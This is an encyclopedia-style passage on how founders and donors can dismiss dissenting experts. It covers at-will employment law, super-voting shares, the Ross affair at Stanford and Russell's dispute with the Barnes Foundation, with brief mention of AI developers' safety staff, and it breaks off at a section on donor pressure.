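# Dismissal of dissenting experts by organisations under founder or donor control

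## Who may dismiss an expert, and what concentrated control means

Disputes over the dismissal of dissenting experts have recurred at American universities, foundations and companies under founder or donor control, from Stanford University in 1900 to artificial intelligence (AI) developers in 2026. A dissenting expert is a researcher or specialist who disagrees with their employer, inside the organisation or in public, on a matter within their expertise. Control is concentrated when one person or a small group can decide who runs the organisation and nobody inside it can overrule them.

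In the usual case, an organisation hires an economist, a curator or a safety researcher for their independent judgment, and the expert then says something in public that displeases the person in control, who can dismiss them. Edward A. Ross, a Stanford professor whose populism ran counter to the founding family's politics, lost his post in 1900, according to the Stanford Historical Society's *How a Stanford Speech Scandal Led to the Invention of Academic Freedom*.

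Fifteen years later, the new American Association of University Professors (AAUP) explained why such dismissals matter to people other than the expert. Its *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*, written by a committee of professors, states that the conclusions of trained experts must be their own, and not "echoes" of the opinions of the public or of those who endow or manage universities. Legislators and administrators who consult an expert need to believe that the advice is disinterested. Once they know that the expert's job depends on agreeing with a benefactor, they have reason to discount even honest and correct advice.

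### At-will employment and three limits on it

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer may dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Muhl (2001), in *The employment-at-will doctrine*, gives the traditional formula, "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all". Employees have the same freedom to resign, and courts once used this symmetry to justify the rule, reasoning that the two sides bargained as equals. In California, where many AI developers are based, *Section 2922* of the Labor Code (2024) allows either party to end an employment of no specified term by giving notice to the other.

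Under this rule, an employer needs no good reason to dismiss an expert who has criticised it. That can change if a contract term or statute restricts the dismissal, or if a reviewing body must agree to it.

A contract may run for a fixed period or allow dismissal only for cause, which generally means poor performance, misconduct or economic necessity. The National Conference of State Legislatures notes that US companies typically negotiate individual agreements only with high-level employees, while unions usually obtain for-cause clauses for the workers they represent. Courts sometimes find an implied contract where nobody signed one. In 1980 the Michigan Supreme Court held the insurer Blue Cross to a personnel manual that promised dismissal only for "just cause". The Minnesota Supreme Court later ruled that a general passage on job security in banking in a bank's handbook created no rights,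 but that a passage setting out specific disciplinary steps did. An employer's declaration that it welcomes dissent arguably resembles the general passage more than the specific one. Muhl explains that an employer can prevent an implied contract by printing a clear disclaimer.

US federal law has forbidden dismissal based on race, religion, sex, age and national origin since the 1960s, and other laws protect employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Statutes rarely protect professional disagreement by itself. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and that protections for private-sector workers generally cover reports of specific wrongs, not warnings about AI safety.

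Courts have added a public-policy exception to the at-will rule, and 43 states recognised the exception as of October 2000. The first case came in California in 1959, after the Teamsters Union told an employee, Peter Petermann, to lie to a legislative committee. He told the truth, and the union fired him the next day. In 1983 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that employees needed to show more than that their conduct was "praiseworthy" or had benefited the public. They had to point to a well-defined policy in existing law. An expert who warns that a lawful project is dangerous may have no such policy to cite.

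Universities went furthest in developing the third limit, the reviewing body. The AAUP committee of 1915 wanted written charges and a trial before a committee chosen by the faculty. It accepted that lay trustees could judge whether a professor neglected assigned duties, but denied that they could judge a professor's opinions. The *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed between the AAUP and an association of colleges, allows the dismissal of a tenured teacher only for adequate cause, with exceptions for retirement and financial emergency. It calls for both a faculty committee and the governing board to consider the case "if possible".

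This kind of review takes place before the dismissal, whereas a contract or statute often gives the expert only a legal claim after losing the job. How much the review protects the expert depends on the reviewers' powers. A committee that the board must hear but can overrule may do little more than delay the dismissal and cause the board some embarrassment, while a committee whose consent is required can prevent it.

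### Routes to control

The oldest way for a founder to keep control is through the founding document. A founder may give property to a university or museum by a trust deed, which names trustees and sets the purposes they must serve. The deed can also contain reserved powers, which let the founder change the terms or direct the trustees, for example, after handing over the property. While those powers last, the trustees hold title to the property, but the founder can still make decisions about it.

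The AAUP committee accepted that trustees of a college endowed to spread a particular doctrine must carry out the deed of gift, and asked only that such a college not "sail under false colors". But it regarded a university that appeals to the general public for money as a public trust, whose trustees had no moral right to bind a professor's conscience. This moral claim did not change the founder's legal powers.

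Founders who control a company usually do so through super-voting shares, which carry several votes each. In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, the founder holds 15 shares with ten votes each, and investors hold the other 85 with one vote each. The founder then has 150 of 235 votes, about 64 percent, with 15 percent of the equity. If the founder sells shares, the effect on control depends on whether those shares keep their extra votes.

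| Founder's position | Founder's votes | Other votes | Founder's part of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 15 shares | 150 | 85 | 64% |
| Sells 5, which keep ten votes each | 100 | 135 | 43% |
| Sells 5, which convert to one vote each | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| Sells 6, which convert to one vote each | 90 | 91 | just under 50% |

If each of the founder's shares has *k* votes and every other share has one, the founder keeps a majority with any fraction of the equity above 1/(*k* + 1). At ten votes a share, that threshold is 9.1 percent. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the same figure and examines 122 American companies that had unequal share classes and a controlling shareholder in 2017. In 43 percent of them, a high-vote share had ten times the votes of an ordinary share. In 92 percent, high-vote shares converted to ordinary ones when sold, which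 slows the founder's loss of control.

A founder who holds a majority of shareholder votes has indirect power over an expert's job. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive or a subordinate dismisses the expert, so the founder need not sign the dismissal. A chief executive who refuses to dismiss the expert can expect the founder to elect directors who will appoint a replacement. In many companies, the founder is also the chief executive.

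Bebchuk and Kastiel also show why a controller with a small stake can care less about the company's losses. Suppose a decision is worth *B* to the controller personally and costs the company *L*, and the controller owns a fraction *α* of the equity. The controller bears only *αL* of the cost, and so gains whenever *L* is below *B*/*α*. They were considering corporate decisions such as acquisitions, but the same arithmetic applies to a dismissal. If removing a critic is worth $3 million to the founder with 15 percent, the founder gains as long as the company loses less than $20 million from staff departures, a damaged reputation and the loss of the expert's work. This arithmetic describes an incentive to dismiss critics, but the studies that Bebchuk and Kastiel collect do not count dismissed researchers; they measure company value and executive pay, among other things.

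A founder can also have direct power to appoint the board. By one account, the controlling family of the New York Times Company could elect 70 percent of the directors with less than 11 percent of the equity. In organisations without shareholders, the charter can let one person or body name the trustees. *Misalignment Under the Radar* reviews nine other devices that are harder to see from outside, including employees' irrevocable grants of their votes to insiders and "golden shares", which carry special powers out of proportion to their number.

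*Supervoters and Stocks*, published by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator, gives the usual argument for founder control, which is that leaders can pursue long-term goals without interference from shareholders who want quick gains. Media companies sometimes defended the structure as a way to protect journalistic integrity. By the same logic, a founder who values dissent can protect an expert from investors who would prefer silence, but only while the founder remains willing to do so.

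Donors can exert pressure without any legal right to decide. Their influence comes from past gifts or the hope of future ones. A board can refuse a donor if it is willing to lose the money, but a board that depends on the money can end up as obedient as one that a founder controls. The AAUP committee thought that pressure from wealthy interests might act "sometimes openly and sometimes subtly", and sometimes without anyone intending it. A university president who expects a benefactor to take offence may act before the benefactor has asked for anything. There may then be no letter or instruction to find, which makes donor influence much harder to prove than a founder's vote.

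### Channels of dissent, retaliation and pretext

An expert can object internally, report to an authority such as a regulator, or speak in public, and legal protection depends on both the channel and what the expert discloses. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defined whistleblowing as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to act. Members who only suggest improvements to practices they dislike are dissenting in another way. Many dissenting experts are therefore not whistleblowers, such as a researcher who publicly calls the employer's strategy unwise but discloses no illegal, immoral or illegitimate practice.

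A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of what it says and who receives it. The typical case is a report to a public authority about a breach of law, but public speech can sometimes qualify. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016) treated public protest as potentially protected if it concerned an alleged breach of the discrimination laws the agency enforces and was not unreasonably disruptive. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes a common route to outside disclosure, in which an organisation punishes internal reports, the bad practice gets worse, and somebody finally goes to the press or a government agency.

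Academic freedom protects a different kind of speech. The AAUP committee divided it into freedom of research, freedom of teaching and freedom of extramural speech, which is what academics say in public outside their teaching and research. Extramural speech was at least one factor in all five of the cases that the association had recently investigated. Under the AAUP principles of 1940, professors who speak as citizens should be free from institutional discipline, so their opinions are protected even if they have not discovered any wrongdoing. A researcher at a company has no such protection by default.

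Retaliation ordinarily means punishing an employee for raising a concern or speaking out. The legal meaning is narrower. *Know Your Rights*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), defines it as dismissal or other adverse action against an employee for activity that the law protects. Adverse action includes subtler treatment, such as leaving someone out of important meetings, if it would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. A dismissal that is retaliation in the ordinary sense can therefore be lawful if no statute protects what the expert said.

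Employers rarely say that they are punishing criticism. OSHA investigators look for protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a link between the activity and the action. They then test whether the employer's explanation is a pretext, meaning a stated reason for dismissal that is not the real one. Winston & Strawn's *EEOC Issues Final Guidance on Employer Retaliation*, a law firm's summary, lists shifting explanations among the evidence of pretext. The employer can answer that it did not know of the complaint or that the employee had performed badly.

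Such disputes are difficult to settle from outside. Sayidali and colleagues, who think almost nobody could prove retaliation, cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Such timing is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since people who raise concerns can also do their jobs badly. Giving a false reason for dismissing an at-will employee is also not generally unlawful in itself. It matters in court mainly when it conceals a reason that the law or a contract forbids.

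### What employers can reasonably ask

Employers have strong reasons for limiting what their experts say. An expert often knows of unpublished results, security weaknesses, clients' data and colleagues' half-formed views. If a specialist may take any of this to a newspaper whenever they think the public ought to know, colleagues stop writing candid memos and partners stop sharing information. An organisation must also be able to take a position. A regulator who hears different accounts from the chief executive and the head of safety cannot tell which one binds the company. Managers also need to trust their advisers, which is hard if an adviser who loses an argument may continue it in the press.

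Scholars and officials sympathetic to dissent concede much of this. Near and Miceli warned that condoning challenges to managers' right to decide "may push the organization into chaos and anarchy". The EEOC weighs the right to oppose discrimination against the employer's need for a stable and productive workplace, and lets employers dismiss a complainant for legitimate reasons. Even the AAUP asks professors to be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they are not speaking for their institution. Experts can also be wrong, and someone in the organisation has to make the decision.

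The dissenter's claim rests on what the public loses when experts are afraid. The AAUP committee compared professors to federal judges, whom a president appoints but may not direct. The comparison fits a company researcher less well, because a company may properly choose what its researchers study. It fits better when outsiders rely on the researcher's findings, for example on whether a product is dangerous. Bargaining power also matters. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the idea that employer and employee have equal bargaining power, reasoning that specialised skills are less marketable. That reasoning applies better to a scholar of a narrow subject than to a researcher whom several firms are trying to hire.

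Confidentiality justifies dismissing an expert who leaks a design, but hardly one who gives an opinion on published facts. Experts can partly address the employer's worry about conflicting public statements by saying clearly that they speak for themselves. Loss of trust is the hardest of the employer's reasons to assess, because it may be genuine, but any employer can claim it about anyone who has criticised the organisation in public.

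### Four questions for every case

Dismissals at a university, a museum and an AI company become comparable with the help of four questions:

1. Who could order the dismissal?
2. Who could have refused?
3. What reason did the employer give?
4. Who reviewed it?

The person who signs the dismissal letter may not be the person who made the decision. In the invented company, the chief executive signs, but the founder has 64 percent of the votes and can decide who the chief executive is. Someone has the power to stop a dismissal only if they can use it and keep their own position afterwards, so a director who can object only by resigning does not have it. The stated reason needs to be compared with what the employer said earlier, the timing of the dismissal, and how the employer treated others who did the same thing without speaking out.

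The EEOC advises employers to review a dismissal independently when a manager proposes it soon after a complaint. In an ordinary firm, someone senior to the manager can do this. When the founder wants the dismissal, everyone senior enough to review it may owe their post to the founder. If so, an independent review has to come from someone the founder cannot remove, such as a court or an outside arbitrator.

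## Dismissals by founders with reserved legal powers, at Stanford and the Barnes Foundation

In 1900, Jane Stanford had authority over everyone at Stanford University. She and her husband Leland, a railroad magnate and US senator, had founded it in memory of their son and reserved powers over it for themselves. After Leland died in 1893, she alone held those powers. When she decided that Edward Ross had to leave, the university's president argued with her for months and then did as she wished.

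### The Founding Grant

Stanford University's *Trustees' Manual* (1908) reprints the Founding Grant, the deed of 11 November 1885 by which Leland and Jane Stanford gave three large farms to 24 trustees. The grant empowered the trustees to appoint the university's president and "remove him at will", and required them to give the president the power to remove professors at will. Its eleventh clause postponed most of the trustees' authority until both founders had died. While either founder lived, that founder was to perform the trustees' duties and exercise their powers.

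Jane Stanford therefore had to act through the president, the biologist David Starr Jordan, to dismiss a professor such as Ross. She could dismiss Jordan at any time without giving a reason, so if he refused, she could replace him with someone more willing.

Other clauses of the Grant let Jane Stanford fill every vacancy among the trustees and change their powers and duties. She had "absolute dominion" over the income from the property and did not have to account to anyone for its use. Her control extended to the payroll. The archive's summaries of her letters, in *Correspondence (outgoing) to David Starr Jordan* (1901), list a telegram in which she consented to a total of $230,000. The Grant let a court remove a trustee for good cause but had no such provision for a founder. The trustees also had little practice in governing, since they held no meetings until 1898, according to *Stanford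 University. Board of Trustees*, an entry in SNAC, a directory of archives.

The arrangement was lawful under a California act of March 1885, which let anyone founding a university, museum or art gallery keep the trustees' powers for life and pass them to a surviving wife. After Jane Stanford gave up her powers, Jordan drafted a statement of the Ross case for the trustees. *Ross Affair* called her the "sole Trustee", and someone, apparently Stanford herself, wrote on the draft, "I was not Trustee but sole Founder." The correction was legally sound, because the trustees held title to the property while she exercised their powers over it.

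### The silver campaign of 1896

Jordan recruited Ross from Cornell and appointed him in February 1893. The country was in a severe depression, and one proposed remedy was "free silver", under which the government would let people exchange silver for currency at well above its market price. Supporters expected this to increase the money supply and make the country less dependent on banks. In the 1896 presidential election, the Democrat William Jennings Bryan supported free silver, while the Republican William McKinley defended the gold standard.

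Ross campaigned publicly for silver. He spoke for Bryan at a Democratic event in San Francisco, and the party published a letter of his as a campaign document, according to Stanford Magazine's *Watch Your Words, Professor* (2015). Jordan returned from the Bering Sea that October to find that Ross had agreed to tour the state for a campaign committee. By Jordan's account, Ross had also given a speech in the university chapel without permission and was writing a partisan "coin catechism" for a local newspaper. Jordan objected most to *Honest Dollars*, a pamphlet with crude cartoons that carried Ross's name and university title. It was on sale on campus, and a party bureau was distributing it.

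Before he saw the pamphlet, Jordan drafted a milder rebuke. He wrote that no institution should limit investigation or belittle its conclusions, but that Stanford could expect its members not to compromise its dignity. He said some of the campaign's surprises had been "distinctly humiliating" to him as president. He also assured Ross that the founder would never impose her own views on the faculty.

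Stanford Magazine reports that Jane Stanford asked Jordan to get rid of Ross at the earliest opportunity. Jordan persuaded her to accept a compromise and moved Ross from the chair of economics and finance to a new one in sociology. In a later statement, Jordan presented the move as his own decision and left out her request. But his notice of a one-year appointment, dated 25 March 1897, began "With the approval of Mrs. Leland Stanford". Jordan discussed the notice with Ross for some days and sent it in April, with a memorandum adding that Ross would leave that August if the university's interests required it.

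Jordan maintained that this arrangement was a probation, which would let Ross find another post without publicity. Ross denied this in a letter to former colleagues, which Jordan kept in his file, writing that he had "never accepted a peculiar, irregular or probational status". Jordan also said that regular professors held appointments of indefinite length, but the economists who later investigated the case found that Stanford reappointed its professors every May. The dispute affected Ross's reputation more than his legal position, because the president could remove both regular and probationary professors at will.

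### A resignation held in reserve

The quarrel revived in April 1900, after Ross lectured on "The Twentieth-Century City" at a Unitarian church in Oakland. He touched on public utilities and predicted that American cities would own their street railways for a time and then return them to private owners under regulation. Someone objected to the lecture, although according to the press statement that Jordan later filed with the other papers, Ross took no position on any local question.

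On 7 May Ross gave a racist speech against Japanese immigration at a mass meeting of organised labour in San Francisco. Jordan had declined an invitation to speak at the same meeting. According to the *San Francisco Call*, whose report Jordan preserved, Ross said that the Chinese and Japanese represented an inferior civilisation and that their presence degraded American labour. If it came to the worst, he said, it would be better to "turn our guns on every vessel bringing Japanese to our shores" than to let the passengers land. In his own summary for the newspapers, he argued that immigrants who could live on less would drag down American living standards, and he left out the line about guns. He later supported eugenics.

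Jane Stanford told the president, David Starr Jordan, on 17 May 1900 that Ross was dangerous and that the university should not keep him (*Correspondence (outgoing) to David Starr Jordan*, 1900). The speech reminded her of Denis Kearney, a labour leader whose attacks on Chinese immigrants had incited violence in San Francisco years before. She had hired an armed guard for her home at that time. Stanford Magazine quotes her complaint that Ross was drawing distinctions between labourers who were "equal in the sight of God". She also accused him of playing into the hands of socialists and called his conduct "the third outburst of partisanship".

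On about 18 May, Ross learned that his post was in danger. On 21 May Jordan sent Jane Stanford a long defence of him. Jordan wrote that Ross's faults were "neither dangerous nor incurable" and that any honest professor of social science would cross somebody's opinions or interests. He added that even in the silver campaign Ross had "never stepped outside of the recognized rights of a professor". Two days later Stanford wrote that her opinion was unchanged and that she had reached it through "disappointment, reflection, and prayer".

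Jordan then looked for a way to satisfy her without openly dismissing Ross. On 26 May he proposed to reappoint Ross as usual, obtain a resignation that Jordan could accept at his discretion, and help Ross find another university. In the meantime, Jordan would answer for Ross's "tactful utterances". Jane Stanford agreed to the reappointment but wanted the resignation to take effect at a fixed time, perhaps after six months. She also wrote that she felt sorry for Ross, who seemed not to have known in 1896 that his campaigning was objectionable. Her remark is evidence against Jordan's version of events, since a man who had spent three years on probation for that campaign would surely have known.

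Jordan reappointed Ross on 2 June, and three days later Ross submitted his resignation, to take effect at the end of the academic year 1900–01. He wrote that he was resigning because Jane Stanford "does not approve of me as an economist". He reserved the right to withdraw the resignation if Jordan had not acted on it by 1 March 1901. Until then, Jordan could use it to end the appointment without bringing charges or calling a hearing, and Ross would officially have left by choice.

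For several months Jordan tried not to use it. He looked for a place for Ross at Harvard. Its president, Charles Eliot, had none to offer and warned of "a great calamity" if people learned that a professor had left Stanford because Jane Stanford wished it. Ross reported that the president of the board of trustees, which governed the university only in name, pleaded with her, as Jordan did. In October Jordan told her that good scholars would not come to Stanford if they thought their positions insecure. She replied that she had given her "final answer".

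Jordan spent the summer in Japan, returned in October and made his last appeal before accepting Ross's resignation in a letter dated Sunday 11 November. Ross reported the acceptance as of the Monday. Jordan wrote that he was acting "with great reluctance" and praised Ross's work and character. Five days before the letter, California had adopted a constitutional amendment confirming the legal trusts on which the university rested. Neither Jordan's statement nor the economists' report mentions the vote.

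On 13 November Ross called student reporters to his office, told them he had been fired, and gave them a long statement for the San Francisco newspapers. He wrote that he had spoken in public three times during the past year and that two of the speeches had brought objections. He said he could not "with self-respect" stay silent on subjects he had studied for years. Jordan ended the appointment at once, on 15 November according to the economists and on 17 November according to Jordan himself. The university sent Ross a cheque for $2,625.02, his salary to the end of July.

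Ross therefore lost his post in two stages. Jane Stanford's wishes forced him to resign, and Jordan then brought his departure forward because Ross had gone to the press. Jordan openly attributed the final dismissal to "the nature of his public statement". The argument over motive is mostly about the forced resignation.

### Partisanship or hostility to his opinions

Jordan justified the dismissal by saying that Ross had broken a rule against partisanship. The founders had wanted a university that no party or sect could use. Jordan told Jane Stanford that he understood her husband's instructions to allow the greatest freedom of opinion on politics and religion, but to forbid anyone from using a university position to advance a political or religious organisation. On this view, Ross could support silver and even publish his reasons, but could not sell campaign literature under his professorial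 title. Jordan treated Ross's speech of May 1900 as a repeat of the same offence, and said the objection was to its tone and the spirit of the meeting.

A committee of alumni came to a similar conclusion after two months of interviews. It found no infringement of free speech and held that Ross had endangered the university's reputation for neutrality. As evidence that Jane Stanford was not hostile to his views on silver, it said she had no opinion on the question in 1896. But the committee interviewed the people involved except her, so its account of her views four years earlier was second-hand.

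Economists meeting in Detroit in December 1900 appointed three of them, from Columbia, Yale and Brown, to investigate Ross's resignation. The Committee of Economists worked by letter and reported on 20 February 1901. Fifteen others who had examined its evidence endorsed the conclusions. The committee found that Jane Stanford's wish had "practically forced" the resignation, which the alumni report had also conceded. It also examined the other reasons in circulation and found no evidence that Ross was immoral, incompetent or neglectful of his duties. Much of its rebuttal came from Jordan's own letters praising Ross.

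One rumour was that Ross had insulted Leland Stanford in class. The magazine writer Charles Lummis claimed that Jane Stanford had said Ross called her husband a thief. On 16 November Jordan wrote that alumni had heard Ross condemn how Leland Stanford became rich, and that a prominent alumnus had told Jane Stanford so. The next day he withdrew the claim about the prominent alumnus, because the alumnus denied it. Ross denied the whole charge. The committee reasoned that the rumour could not have been Jordan's reason for accepting the resignation in any case, since Jordan admitted on 16 November that he had never heard of it before.

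The committee concluded that Jane Stanford's objections were due "in part at all events" to Ross's position on silver and to what he had said about immigration and municipal ownership. It inferred her motive partly from the timing, because she acted just after the May speech, but she would have acted at the same time if she had objected to the speech's tone. It also relied on letters it did not print, although it offered to publish them if necessary. Its firmest conclusion was that Jordan, in May, had found nothing improper in the speeches for which Ross was in trouble.

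Jordan's answers made matters worse for the university. On 7 January 1901 he told the economists that Ross had given none of the true reasons for his dismissal, and that it was not advisable to state them. He referred further questions to three senior professors, who wrote that the removal was "not due primarily" to Ross's views on immigration or municipal ownership, so those views may have played some part. In February Jordan denied that any economic opinion had caused the dismissal and said only that Ross was "not the proper man for the place he held". He gave a fuller explanation, based on *Honest Dollars* and the alleged probation, in the statement he drafted after Jane Stanford had left power.

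In that statement, Jordan also misdescribed his defence of Ross. He claimed that he wrote the letter of 21 May at Ross's request, as a testimonial to Ross's teaching and character, which he said were not at issue. But in the letter he went through the disputed speeches one by one and found nothing to condemn. He also contrasted the fuss over Ross with the freedom of eastern professors who had campaigned for gold. Jordan may have changed his mind later or exaggerated on behalf of a colleague he liked, but the two documents cannot both give his honest judgment of 1896.

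Academe Blog's *The Ross Case*, from the magazine of the professors' association, notes that Stanford professors who publicly backed McKinley in 1896 received no reprimand. This suggests that the rule against partisanship was applied unevenly, though Jordan could have answered that nobody else had sold a cartoon pamphlet on campus. The Oakland lecture is harder for him to explain, because Ross gave it in a church, outside any election campaign, and predicted that the street railways would end up in private hands. If that lecture was the second of the three "outbursts of partisanship", as seems likely, Jane Stanford was using "partisanship" for opinions that served no party.

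Her family also had interests at stake. Leland Stanford had employed Asian labourers to build his railroad. The archivists' account in Stanford University Libraries' *Edward Alsworth Ross papers* mentions her indignation at the idea of public ownership of railroads, but describes her as worried mainly about the university's reputation and especially shocked by Ross's stand against the Japanese, which she considered racist. Jordan wrote to Ross on 15 June that she liked him personally and had no wish to limit free speech, according to the Online Archive of California. Jordan was a go-between trying to keep the peace, so his report of her feelings is weak evidence either way.

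She probably objected both to Ross's views and to his voicing them as a Stanford professor, and she is unlikely to have separated the two. Many people now would share her disgust at the speech. The procedure was flawed because she alone decided what counted as partisan. Jordan, Ross and the head of the trustees each told her she was wrong, but none of them could refer the question to anyone else.

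Jordan insisted to the end that the founder had not made the decision. He wrote that the deed gave him the power of removal, and that nobody could share the responsibility or charge it to her. He was formally correct, and his account also suited her. According to Stanford University Libraries, she affirmed his authority as president in public while pressing for the dismissal in private. Jordan denied that opinions had played any part, but warned that they might next time, because "Erratic opinions indicate erratic character".

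### Resignations and press coverage

Newspapers from San Francisco to New York covered the story. The *San Francisco Chronicle* of 14 November reported that Ross's speeches had "excited her wrath" and that Jordan had tried and failed to save him. Jordan replied the next day that Ross was not a martyr to free speech and that "pressure of capital" had not caused his departure. By December, The Spectator in London had published *Universities and Freedom of Teaching* (1900), which compared the case with the earlier departure of Brown University's president, also supposedly over silver. In March the magazine printed a reply, *Universities and Freedom of Teaching* (1901), from a correspondent closer to the events, who called the story a newspaper invention.

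The coverage did not save Ross's job, and it turned Jordan against him. Jordan called Ross "a shameless adventurer" in a letter to Jane Stanford of 21 November, according to the archive's summary in Jordan, *Correspondence (incoming)*. Ten days earlier, he had written that colleagues held Ross in high esteem. Jordan also accused Ross of misusing confidential material in the press statement. He withdrew this accusation in December after talking to Ross, but the later statement for the trustees again accused Ross of breaking a confidence, this time by passing a letter to the economists.

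George Howard, the head of history and one of the founding professors, denounced the dismissal to his class on the morning the news appeared. He blamed wealthy interests and later issued a public statement. Jordan demanded an apology. Howard refused, and in January 1901 he resigned at Jordan's request. He was the second professor removed for speech, in his case for criticising the university itself. Jane Stanford complained of Howard's "disloyalty" in a letter the following month, but there is no sign that Jordan needed pressure from her.

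More professors left after Howard. Stanford Magazine names four: William Henry Hudson in English, Charles Little in mathematics, David Spencer in history and the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy. In a lecture reported by Stanford News, the historian of education Emily Levine put the total at seven besides Ross, or about 10 percent of the faculty. The seven apparently include Howard, who did not leave voluntarily. Most of the faculty stayed, and the students passed a resolution of confidence in Jordan. The three professors who answered the economists on his behalf wrote that they knew the facts and did not regard Ross's removal as an attack on free speech.

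The damage to the university's reputation is difficult to measure. In 1913 the psychologist James McKeen Cattell, a campaigner for professors' rights, gave his opinion that Stanford had not recovered its lost prestige and would not for another generation. *The New York Times* called the affair "the only serious cloud" over the university in its 1905 obituary of Jane Stanford. Ross went on to teach at Nebraska and then for many years at Wisconsin, and became president of the American Sociological Society. Lovejoy and Edwin Seligman, who had chaired the economists' inquiry, helped to found the AAUP in 1915, though Academe Blog doubts there is much evidence beyond their involvement that the Ross case led to it.

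Jordan had given way to keep the peace, but Jane Stanford trusted him less afterwards. She had been travelling in Europe for part of 1900 and had expected him to settle the matter quietly. According to Stanford University Libraries, she did not understand that he had no control over what Ross told the newspapers. From then on, she questioned his actions on salaries, hiring and the growth of the academic programme.

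### The end of the founder's powers

Jane Stanford gave up her reserved powers on 1 June 1903. It would be easy to read this as a consequence of the Ross affair, but the transfer had begun earlier. The court decree reprinted in Stanford University's manual sets out the steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1897 | She amends the trusts and conveys bonds to the trustees |
| May 1899 | She conveys, or confirms the transfer of, property across California |
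| July 1900 | She hands over further bonds |
| November 1900 | The constitutional amendment confirms the trusts |
| February 1901 | The legislature lets the trustees act as a corporation |
| March 1903 | A new law allows a founder to resign reserved powers |
| June 1903 | She resigns hers |
| July 1903 | A court confirms the resignation and the trustees' title |

Two of these steps came before the speech of May 1900. Jordan wrote that the surviving founder had succeeded "after ten years" in passing her trust to the board safely and legally, which also suggests a long effort to secure the endowment. The affair may have strengthened her wish to finish the task, but the documents do not show this.

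Jane Stanford remained part of the university's government, becoming a trustee and president of the board in July 1903. All her fellow trustees owed their places to her or her husband, but she now had to win a vote and could no longer exercise the board's powers alone.

Jane Stanford had also used her reserved powers to discourage professors from speaking on politics. In her October 1902 amendments to the trusts, she noted that professors elsewhere had almost entirely avoided speaking publicly on divisive questions, and hoped that Stanford's would "follow their example". This did not ban political speech, but it was now part of the university's governing documents. Professors who remembered Ross's removal would have understood it as a warning.

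The new rules on dismissal are more closely connected to the case. According to Stanford Magazine, Jane Stanford asked a committee in 1904 to examine how the university appointed and removed its faculty. On 31 March that year, the university adopted articles that created an Advisory Board of nine professors. Their colleagues elected them by sealed ballot for three-year terms, five from groups of departments and four at large. The president had to submit recommendations for appointment, promotion and dismissal to the board for approval before they could take effect or go to the trustees. The professors could take any disagreement with the president to the trustees by a two-thirds vote.

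No such body existed in 1900. If it had, Jordan would have had to persuade nine elected professors that Ross should leave, and he could have truthfully told Jane Stanford that the decision was not his alone. The professors might still have agreed with him. John Branner, one of the three professors who defended the dismissal, was then vice-president, and Howard's fate showed that open disagreement was risky.

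The safeguard was also weaker than it looks. The articles were subject to the president's existing powers under the Founding Grant, including removal at will, and the trustees could amend or repeal them. The articles also required the president to tell the trustees whether the Advisory Board had approved a proposal, which suggests that a proposal without its approval might still reach them. The trustees had just taken over the university and needed rules for its faculty, so they would probably have written some even if Ross had kept his post. The affair is the most likely reason that the articles included a check on dismissals, although the evidence is mainly that the check came after the affair.

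### Barnes and Russell

Four decades later, the philosopher Bertrand Russell fell out with another founder. Unlike Ross, he could go to court to hold his employer to a fixed term.

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic called Argyrol. In 1922 he set up the Barnes Foundation outside Philadelphia to teach art using his own collection of paintings. Like the Stanfords, he gave property under a trust deed and kept the right to change the deed's terms while he lived. Nobody inside the foundation could overrule him. He was its president, and his fellow trustees included his wife and a long-standing employee.

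Russell needed a job in 1940 because a New York judge had just annulled his appointment at City College, after a campaign against his views on sex and religion. Barnes, who knew about the scandal, offered him a five-year contract to lecture on the history of philosophy from January 1941. He first proposed a salary of $6,000 a year, then raised it to $8,000 so that Russell would not have to depend on popular lecturing elsewhere.

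Russell continued to give some outside lectures, which Barnes came to regard as a breach of the agreement. Barnes had also quarrelled with Russell's wife, Patricia; one complaint was that she knitted during her husband's classes. At the end of December 1942 the foundation dismissed Russell with three days' notice, citing his outside lectures.

The dispute was more about where Russell spoke than what he said. Barnes hired Russell just after he had lost another post over his opinions, so hostility to those opinions is an unlikely motive for the dismissal, and Russell is a less clear example of a dissenting expert than Ross. But Barnes was as free to dismiss someone over a personal quarrel as Jane Stanford was over a political one.

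Russell's contract had three years left to run. He sued, and in 1943 a federal court in Philadelphia found that the foundation had broken the contract. His unpaid salary came to $24,000, and the court awarded him $20,000 after allowing for what he could expect to earn elsewhere. The foundation appealed and lost. The fixed term had let Russell take his dismissal to a judge whom Barnes could neither appoint nor remove. But by the time of the ruling he had been out of the post for most of a year, and the court did not reinstate him. Barnes had wanted the dismissal, but the judgment was against the foundation, so he did not personally owe the damages.

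## Donor pressure without legal control, and how universities limited it

Jane Stanford and Albert Barnes could decide who stayed because their founding documents gave them that power. A donor without that power who wants an expert dismissed has to work through someone else, usually a president, dean or chief executive whose duties include raising money. The donor complains about something the expert has said, or the administrator expects a complaint. Nobody has to mention money, because the administrator already knows what the donor gives. The administrator weighs keeping the expert against past and hoped-for gifts, acts against the expert, and gives a reason the organisation can defend in public, such as poor manners or a problem with paperwork.

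To prove donor influence, a critic has to show that a donor tried to affect the decision and that the organisation would have decided differently without the donor's pressure. Emails can prove the attempt, but its effect depends on the administrator's reasons, which are much harder to document. Donors tend to complain at the same time as students, alumni and strangers, and an administrator who already shared the donor's opinion of the expert can sincerely deny yielding to pressure.

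### Andrews at Brown and Bemis at Chicago

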